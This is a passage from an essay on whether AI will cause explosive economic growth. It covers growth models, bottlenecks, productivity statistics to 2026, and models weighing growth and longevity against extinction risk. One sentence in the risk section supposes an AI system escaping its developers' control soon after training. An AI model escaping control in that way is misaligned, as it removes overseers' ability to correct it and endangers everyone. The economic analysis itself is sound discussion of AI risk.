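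Their next argument needs no new ideas at all, only cheap digital workers. In a standard growth model with constant technology, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of a digital worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimated the cost from the price of computing in 2023 and a central estimate of how much computation a human brain does, and arrived at $15,000 per worker. At that price an investment rate of 20% is enough, which is ordinary for a rich country. If the brain does ten times as much computation, each digital worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, though, so even that cost would fall below $10,000 within a decade. The calculation assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out robot bodies, and industrial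 robots cost around $100,000 each. It also treats more output as if it were always worth having, whereas people with twice as many factories may not want twice as much of the same goods.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider AI that never learns to do every task. If unlimited machines did 90% of tasks and every worker moved to the remaining 10%, output could rise 100-fold. That is growth of 58% a year if spread over ten years, but less than 5% a year over a century. They consider this their weakest argument, partly because it assumes unlimited machines. By their estimate, all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million digital workers.

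Governments might restrict AI enough to prevent any of this. The two authors think that unlikely, because the potential gains would give every government a reason to permit AI and every company a reason to evade the rules. They compare such restrictions to England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. Smugglers took machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

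### Bottlenecks

Many economists accept these mechanisms but expect slower growth because of bottlenecks, which are essential inputs that are hard to increase. How serious a bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. A plentiful input can eventually replace a scarce one if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however plentiful the other becomes.

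Suppose that an economy has two equally important groups of tasks, designing houses and building them, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Output is then

Y = 2 ÷ (1/X + 1/Z)

where X is the amount of design work and Z is the amount of building work. If both start at 1, output is 2 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1. Now AI makes design work limitless while building work stays the same. 1/X falls to zero, and output becomes 2 ÷ (0 + 1) = 2. Output only doubles, even though half of all tasks have become free. Most of that gain comes early, too: ten times as much design work already raises output to 1.8.

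Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the American economy. They call scarce tasks "weak links", after the chain that is only as strong as its weakest one. If tasks that account for a share s of costs become limitless and everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so limitless software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third. Making all of it limitless would raise GDP by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, by half if σ is 0.5, and more than threefold if σ is 0.75.

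These gains are much smaller than the 100-fold increase that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated with nearly the same model. If 90% of the economy becomes limitless and σ is 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 10-fold increase. That formula assumes workers stay in their old jobs, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu get another factor of 10 by assuming they move to the remaining human tasks. In the housing example, if all the designers retrained as builders, Z would double as well and output would quadruple. It is better to assume that workers stay put for the first year or two after a breakthrough, but that they move over a period of decades.

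Jones and Tonetti also look at how automation has raised growth in the past. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their TFP growth since then, even though the machines they already used kept improving. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate when machines took over each task, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the difference shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1.

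They then simulate the future in two ways. If machines everywhere keep improving at their past rate, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, nears 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so how long the changes take is more informative than the dates on which they happen. Even in this simulation, automating the last weak links takes 40 years.

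Growth in the very long run depends on those last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that may still need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia during a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

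Weak links other than human labour can also limit growth. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly and face physical limits on their efficiency. They argue that growth ends up depending on "what is essential but hard to improve". A superintelligence that still needed electricity, land and time for experiments could be limited by them.

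### The range of forecasts

Most of the forecasts below come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers on whether AI will make some countries pull ahead of others economically, as the Industrial Revolution did. They include estimates by the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), the bank Goldman Sachs, the accounting firm PwC, and Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, in a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements. The simulations by Jones and Tonetti are a more recent addition.

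| Forecast | Effect | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | GDP 0.9–1.6% higher after 10 years (US) | Firms profitably use AI for less than 5% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | GDP 1.5% higher after 10 years (US) | Firms adopt generative AI gradually and gain from it once |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | GDP 7% higher after 10 years (world) | Generative AI does up to a quarter of current work and spreads widely |
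| PwC (2025) | GDP 1–15% higher after 10 years (world) | The result depends on how far people trust and adopt AI |
| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | GDP 20–45% higher after 10 years (US) | Every industry benefits at least somewhat |
| Jones and Tonetti | Income per person 3% above trend in 2040, or 2.4 times trend (US) | Machines improve as in business generally, or as fast as computers |
| Hanson | Growth of 45% or more a year (world) | Machines can do every job |

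The forecasts from 2023 and 2024 assumed much weaker AI than the agents of 2026. They covered programs that draft text, answer questions and help with code, and mostly left out AI that does research. Penn Wharton's estimate is newer but makes similar assumptions. Hanson's assumed the most powerful AI, even though it is the oldest in the table. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that every estimate it collected, except Hanson's, assumes AI can only partly replace human labour.

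The Council also suggests that the lowest forecasts have already proved too low, because investment in AI added to American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But building data centres raises GDP during construction, even if nobody later uses them productively. Acemoglu's estimate is about productivity, so a construction boom does not refute it.

### What would show who is right?

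Optimists think AI differs from earlier machines because it can replace the people who find ideas and remove bottlenecks. Electricity and computers changed almost every industry without raising long-run growth, but engineers still had to redesign factories and offices around them, one process at a time. An AI that can do whatever a person can would require less redesign, and companies could add more of it by buying chips. Besiroglu adds that bottlenecks attract investment. If design becomes free and construction stays expensive, anyone who can automate construction will make a fortune, and a vast amount of AI will be available to work on the problem. He put the chance that AI of human ability arrives this century at about 80%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at 65%. Multiplying the two gives about even odds, as in his work with Erdil.

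Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest simulation in the version of the Jones and Tonetti paper it discusses. It attributes the difference partly to automation happening earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

The sceptics' best evidence is that American growth has stayed close to 2% a year despite a long history of automation. Machines have taken over the work of dockers, assembly-line workers and human calculators. Rising wages have always made it profitable to automate expensive labour, and companies have spent more and more on research to do it. Clancy concludes that a model in which these forces produce explosive growth is probably missing something, and he distrusts any model applied so far outside the conditions it was built to explain. He gave explosive growth a 10% to 20%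 chance even if AI could do most or all human work. Sceptics can doubt explosive growth without expecting AI to disappoint. In the slower simulation by Jones and Tonetti, growth eventually approaches 19% a year if the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking towards zero, but only long after everyone now alive has died.

Growth figures will not settle the argument soon, because in that slower simulation an economy that eventually automates everything looks the same for about 75 years as one that never automates the last 3% of tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement largely to weak links, which are also the best place to look for an answer.

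The key number is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. It starts at 1.7% in the slower simulation and 4% in the faster one. If those rates held, machines would take over half of the remaining tasks in about 41 and 17 years, respectively. Besiroglu expected the computing power to automate 90% of tasks to arrive no more than a few decades after the power to automate 20%. If the gap were 25 years and companies automated tasks as soon as they could, machines would take over about 8% of the remaining human tasks each year.

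AI could take over programming and office work quickly in both the optimists' and the sceptics' models, so the kind of task automated matters as well as the number. If robots begin to rewire old buildings for less than an electrician charges within a few years of AI taking over most programming, the optimists' model is the better one. The sceptics are right about weak links if programming becomes almost free while electricians' wages keep rising for decades.

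## Has AI raised productivity so far?

American output per hour has grown faster in the past few years than it did in the 2010s, but AI probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Programmers and AI researchers have gained much more from AI than the economy as a whole has.

### The official figures

The table shows how fast labour productivity has grown in American businesses outside farming. The annualised figure is the growth that would result if a quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Most of the numbers come from the September edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The annualised figures for the last two quarters and the latest yearly figure come from the Bureau's November data, which Mutikani reported in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*.

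| Quarter | Annualised growth | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | −0.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025, second | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 2025, third | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| 2025, fourth | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 2026, first | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 2026, second | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 2026, third | 3.6% | 2.1% |

In November the Bureau also raised its annual estimates, to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), an article in the Polish business daily Parkiet. The figures for some earlier quarters in the table may therefore have changed slightly.

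Quarterly productivity figures vary too much to show a trend, and revisions can be large. In January the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity in the third quarter of 2025 grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% and was 1.9% higher than a year earlier. By September it had raised those figures to 5.2% and 2.5%, because it found that people had worked fewer hours than it first thought. Its estimate of output stayed the same.

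Averages over several years are more reliable. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over a decade, the faster rate would raise output per hour by 24% and the slower one by 16%. But the average since 1947 is 2.1%, so growth has only returned to about its long-run average.

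The timing does not fit AI very well either. Productivity grew faster in 2024, when most people used AI for short tasks, than in 2025 or in the year to September 2026, when companies had agents that could work for hours. Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity is still small and that the recent improvement probably has causes older than the spread of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code).

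### How much comes from building data centres?

How much a new data centre adds to GDP depends on where its equipment comes from, because

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company buys $100 million of servers from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP stays the same. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calculates that by the third quarter of 2026 American spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumes that three quarters of it went on imports. The part that adds directly to GDP is therefore

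1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%

When Furman ran these numbers through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which also allows for changes in interest rates, GDP again came out about 0.3% higher. Rising share prices during the boom made many Americans richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total to 0.6%. These gains built up over about two years, so even the larger one added only about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth.

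The forecasting firm Capital Economics likewise estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). This is far below the 1.3% annual rate that the Council of Economic Advisers gave for the first half of that year. Different treatment of imports is a likely reason for the gap.

Investment also raises productivity less than it raises GDP. The electricians who wire a data centre add to the country's hours as well as its output, so they raise output per hour only if they produce more in an hour than the average worker does. *Something feels weird about this economy* (Smith, 2026) cites the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who thinks that data centres have raised productivity in manufacturing. Output per hour in American factories grew by 1.8% in 2025, up from 0.3% the year before. But manufacturing is only about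 a tenth of the economy, so a 1.5-point improvement there adds roughly 0.15 points to national productivity growth.

### How much comes from weak hiring?

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.3% and hours by only 0.2%, so productivity grew by 2.1%. Slow growth in hours therefore accounts for much of the productivity growth. Employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised*. They cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*.

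Output per hour can rise even when businesses haven't found a better way to operate. If a restaurant gets busier but its owner is afraid to hire, the same waiters serve more tables, and the gain ends once they can't go any faster. Similarly, Smith points out that American businesses have been running their equipment for more hours of the day, which raises TFP as economists usually measure it even if the technology has not changed.

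The Business Times reports that tariffs and the immigration crackdown have reduced both the demand for and the supply of workers, and that companies investing in AI are unsure how many people they will need. AI may therefore be holding back hiring before it has made anyone more efficient.

A change in who works can also change average productivity. If eight workers produce $60 an hour and two produce $20, the average is $52. If one of the two less productive workers leaves the country, the average rises to nearly $56, although each remaining worker produces the same amount as before. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) mentions immigration as a possible influence on the American figures for 2024 and 2025.

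Still, a weak labour market is unlikely to explain everything. Productivity often jumps after a recession because firms have laid people off, then slows when they hire again. This time, unemployment was only 4% in November 2026. The Productivity Institute puts the underlying trend at 2.5% a year, up from less than 2% between 2009 and 2019. The Wells Fargo economist Nicole Cervi says in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that weak hiring may even hold productivity down, because when few people change jobs, fewer end up in work that suits them better.

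### Do the industries that use AI improve faster?

If AI is raising productivity, the industries that use it most should show larger gains. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, tested this in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*. They combined quarterly productivity figures for each industry with a Census Bureau survey that asks firms whether they use AI. They then compared 2010 to 2019 with the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025.

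They first calculated how much each industry contributed to national productivity growth:

contribution = industry's productivity growth × industry's share of the economy

An industry that makes up 2% of the economy and becomes 5% more productive adds 0.1 percentage points to overall productivity growth. An industry that makes up 12% would add the same amount with a gain of less than 1%.

Total growth roughly doubled between the two periods, from 1.2% to 2.5% a year, but it came from fewer industries. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked the industries by their contribution to growth. The lowest-ranked industries, which make up 64% of the economy, together contributed roughly nothing, so all of the net gain came from the remaining 36%. Retail, information, property and professional services contributed most, as they had in the 2010s.

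In industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity tended to grow about 2 points faster. Differences in AI use statistically accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries. This link is moderate and may not be causal, because firms already growing quickly may have more money to spend on AI.

The link almost disappeared when Çakır Melek and Miller compared AI use with the change in each industry's contribution since the 2010s. AI use accounted for less than 3% of the variation in that change across industries. For example, manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information industry's, although manufacturers use AI less.

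The study is good evidence that AI did not cause most of the acceleration up to mid-2025, but weaker evidence that AI had no effect. A small industry can gain a lot from AI and still barely affect the national total, and the survey counts a firm that occasionally uses a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around agents. The data also end before the much more capable agents of 2026.

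Other attempts to find an effect have given mixed results. Economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, found in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that AI raised productivity, but the result was less robust under different assumptions about when AI had spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs analysts found no meaningful link across the economy but gains of around 30% in two uses.

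### Inside companies

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. If the businesses using AI produce a quarter of the country's output and AI has made them 5% more efficient over three years, national productivity would be 1.25% higher, or about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. The November revisions alone changed the annual figures by 0.2 points, so a gain of this size would be hard to detect.

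Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Profit is an imperfect guide to productivity, though, because competition can force a firm to pass its savings on to customers.

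AI should help most in software, where the gains are large but uneven. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by writing worse code. But they could also have met it by splitting their work into smaller pieces, so the amount of useful software may not have doubled.

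According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The weak-link model can produce a gap of this size. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, that testing, review and design make up the rest, and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If coding rises to 2.8 times its old level and the other work stays the same, the number of releases is multiplied by

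1 ÷ (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) ≈ 1.3

The 36% is chosen to fit the result, so the calculation does not prove that the model is right. But it shows that a huge gain in coding is compatible with a modest gain in finished software. The flat downloads suggest another limit, since people have only so much use for new programs. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee in June that gains on individual tasks do not automatically become gains for a whole firm, partly because the firm also has to invest in other things.

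### AI's record in research

The growth argument depends even more on research than on office work, and AI has improved very quickly at research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated how often its agents completed assigned research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

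The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Bloom and his co-authors measure research effort by spending, so a laboratory could make discoveries faster and still see its research productivity fall if its spending grew faster than its rate of discovery.

AI has also become good at deciding what to investigate. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Computing power is scarce in AI research, so choosing better experiments eases a shortage that hiring more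 researchers would not.

The most striking successes are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists assume, then for many problems of finding the best arrangement, such as a schedule, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction, so AI can do more than recombine familiar methods. Carollo and colleagues give another example, the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move.

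### Does success in checkable fields carry over?

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an AI can try thousands of arguments and easily discard the failures, and its developers can train it on the ones that work. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists, but computers can't verify that a new drug works, so doctors still have to give it to patients and wait. Computers also can't confirm in advance that a reorganised hospital will run better or that customers will want a new product.

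If AI improved only at work that can be checked, all other work would become a weak link that limits output. The software studies look like an early case of this. Programmers now produce far more code, which they can test by running it, but they have no way to test whether anyone will download the result.

Whether a task can be checked is a useful guide to how soon AI will master it, but some evidence suggests the guide is incomplete. Choosing a promising experiment takes judgement, yet the models in *TasteVal* got better at it within months. OpenAI's agents also did poorly at some engineering work that people can test fairly easily.

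In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that people and organisations, more than the models, will determine the pace of change. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, retrain its staff and change how it admits patients.

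### Could the gains simply be late?

Important technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not recover until 1995. Baily, Byrne and colleagues think that generative AI resembles such technologies and can also help people make further inventions, but they warn that people have historically been slow to put revolutionary technologies to use.

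Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford calls the usual pattern a productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $20 million of goods a year, and the firm assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to $19 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The redesign is a valuable investment, but the statistics don't count it. The next year all 100 people use the new methods and produce $22 million. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although the new methods are only 10% better than the old ones.

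Brynjolfsson believes the United States has now moved from the investment phase to a "harvest phase", according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He based this partly on an estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025. The official figure is now 2.3%, lower than in 2024, which weakens his case. The Decoder adds that spending on AI infrastructure may have driven the growth he cites, and that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Furman, who is more cautious, thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

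The J-curve explains why a successful technology may show little benefit at first, but a disappointing technology would look much the same in its early years. If AI is following the J-curve, the gains should spread beyond a few industries, and a repeat of the Kansas City study should find a stronger link between an industry's use of AI and its contribution to growth.

Late productivity gains are also hard to use as an argument for building AI faster, since firms could use a delay in the release of better models to learn to use the ones they have. But more capable agents might shorten the reorganisation by doing some of it, in which case a delay would lose more of the gains. The loss would be greatest in AI research, where the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish alone doubled in seven months without changes in the rest of the economy.

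## How much danger would faster growth justify?

Even if AI brings the growth its supporters expect, those who want to build it faster for the sake of growth still have to show that the gain is worth the added danger. Charles Jones, who built the models of research productivity, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for much higher incomes. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

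### Weighing income against survival

To compare income with survival, Jones needs a price for a year of life. A typical US estimate puts the value of preventing a 40-year-old's death at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that person might still live. That is roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year, so Jones treats a year of life as worth six years of consumption.

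He measures how good a year of life is with a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c if γ is 1

Here c is consumption, with today's average set to 1, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death, which has a utility of zero. Risk aversion, γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When a person's consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. A year of life today has a utility of 6, so ū is 6, 7 or 6.5 when γ is 1, 2 or 3.

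Now suppose that AI offers a single gamble. With probability p everyone dies at once, and otherwise everyone's income is ten times as high from then on. Without AI, incomes stay where they are. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − p) × u(10) > u(1), which means p < 1 − 6 ÷ u(10)

| Risk aversion | Utility today | Utility at ten times the income | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 + ln 10 = 8.30 | 1 − 6/8.30 = 28% |
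| 2 | 7 − 1 = 6 | 7 − 1/10 = 6.90 | 1 − 6/6.90 = 13% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/2 = 6 | 6.5 − 1/200 = 6.495 | 1 − 6/6.495 = 8% |

If risk aversion (γ) is 2, a tenfold income makes a year of life only 15% better. Even an infinite income would make it only 17% better, because utility can never rise above ū. The highest acceptable risk would then be 14% instead of 13%, so the very wide range of growth forecasts matters much less than it seems to. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so an infinite income would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and much of economics assumes that γ is above 1.

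For people with higher risk aversion, his own figures are lower because incomes would grow without AI too. He compares growth of 10% a year with AI to 2% without it. At 2%, incomes still reach ten times today's level after about 116 years, so AI mostly brings forward wealth people would have had later. The highest acceptable risk is then 4.9% if γ is 2 and 1.9% if γ is 3. The limit rises to 35% if γ is very close to 1, since people with nearly logarithmic utility keep gaining as incomes rise far beyond tenfold.

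Jones also considers a danger that builds up for as long as people use AI. Society should then keep using it until

value of a year of life (in years of consumption) = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right-hand side is 10. Life is worth 6 today and becomes more valuable as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, it reaches 10 when 6 + ln c = 10, so consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, the condition is 7c − 1 = 10, so consumption has to rise only 57%. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

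If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5. Life is already worth more than that, so society should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. Doubling the estimated risk therefore reduces the justified period of use from 40 years to zero, and nobody can estimate the danger of superintelligence to within a factor of two.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Extra income loses value quickly for people who are already rich, but extra years of healthy life do not. Suppose AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In Jones's model, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% if γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if γ is 3. Cancer and extinction both kill the person deciding, so a fall in one risk can make up for a rise in the other. Someone who values every year of life equally would accept up to a 50%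 chance of dying now to live 200 years instead of 100, even with no gain in income.

The case for accepting great danger therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth. It also depends on the medical gains coming from the dangerous systems. If specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which could not take over, delivered half of the increase in lifespan, people would be risking extinction only for the other half.

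### The people who die while others wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has put the medical case most forcefully. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing the operation is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that the average person now has 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy if

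(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 97%

The 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom's more useful calculations include the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk from launching is 20% and safety work lowers it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. In his model, one person in 40 dies during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting lowers the average person's chance of survival by 2.5% × 0.8 = 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel out, and he recommends waiting only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the same calculation gives a wait of more than nine years.

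The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone the same 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. At that death rate, waiting a year in the 20% example loses 0.6 points and gains 2, so it would be worth waiting several years.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, and then to slow after they have solved the easier problems. This plan requires somebody to be able to stop when the technology is most valuable. He also warns that pauses can go wrong. For example, a pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, and research may continue in secret or move to the military.

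His model also implies that progress in ordinary medicine, including medicine that uses weaker AI, strengthens the case for waiting, because fewer people would die during the delay. If doctors found another way to slow ageing by 90% within five years, most people now alive could expect to live another 50 years, and it might make sense to put off superintelligence for that long.

### Is standing still dangerous too?

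Some people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival also oppose slowing technology down. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that stagnation would prolong a dangerous period in history. People already know how to make nuclear weapons and engineer viruses, and if technology stopped advancing, they would live with those dangers indefinitely, without better defences.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned this idea into a model. The danger in any year depends on the level of technology, and

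chance of long-run survival = e^(−X)

where X is the sum of the yearly risks. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 0.2% risk each year. If the stage lasts 100 years, X is 0.2 and the chance of surviving it is 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 90%. If technology stops there for good, the chance of survival falls to 14% after a thousand years and keeps falling towards zero.

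Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety. If γ is 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to 13. Rich societies should therefore give up more consumption to avoid disaster, so the danger may rise at first and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets's proposal that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. In one of their simulations, jumping ten years ahead raises the 65% chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

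This requires governments to respond to the danger reasonably well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a failure to coordinate could prevent the shift towards safety. The result also applies to faster progress in technology as a whole, including vaccines and other defences, whereas the growth argument is for speeding up AI in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at their own pace, regardless of progress in other technology. If technology advances slowly enough, humanity may survive indefinitely, but if it advances faster, a catastrophe becomes certain. AI would fit this example if the people working out how to control it needed time more than they needed better models.

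The model also assumes that the danger comes from technologies people already have. Much of the danger from AI may instead come from building something new, such as a system that escapes control soon after its developers train it. If each invention carries a fixed risk, making the same inventions faster doesn't change the total risk. Speed adds to the danger if making several inventions at once is riskier than making them one at a time, for instance because nobody has time to learn from the first before starting the next.

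In the abstract of a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good reason not to halt technology permanently, but a much weaker reason to hurry AI, because people could develop defences against pandemics and nuclear war faster while developing superintelligence more slowly.

### When harm is hard to undo

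People have a reason to go slowly if they can learn about a danger by waiting and cannot easily reverse a mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which every industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

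In their numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous is 20% at first, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Each quiet year is therefore mildly reassuring. After t years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come is

0.2 × e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.2 × e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

which is about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would cost each industry using the technology between one and five times its output, and that half of those industries could not switch back. The best plan is to begin with the least dangerous industries and add others as confidence grows. It takes about 40 years for the whole economy to adopt the technology if it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

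If the technology adds 1.8 points to growth, adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong. And if its benefits will grow for a very long time, people lose only a small share of them by starting late. This contradicts the usual growth argument, in which larger benefits are always a reason to hurry.

The result holds only if the damage from a disaster would exceed the benefits. For smaller dangers, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the amount society learns doesn't depend on how many industries use the technology. People have discovered many of AI's problems by using it, so they would learn less from a delay in which nobody deployed it than society learns from 40 years without a disaster in the model. This favours trying AI where mistakes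 do little harm. Acemoglu and Lensman propose something similar, which is that governments could leave the safer industries alone and bar AI from the most dangerous ones until the risk is low enough.

Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. But uncertain rules also do harm. Gans (2024) cites Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% when manufacturers faced a possible extension of their legal liability.

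### Spending money as well as time

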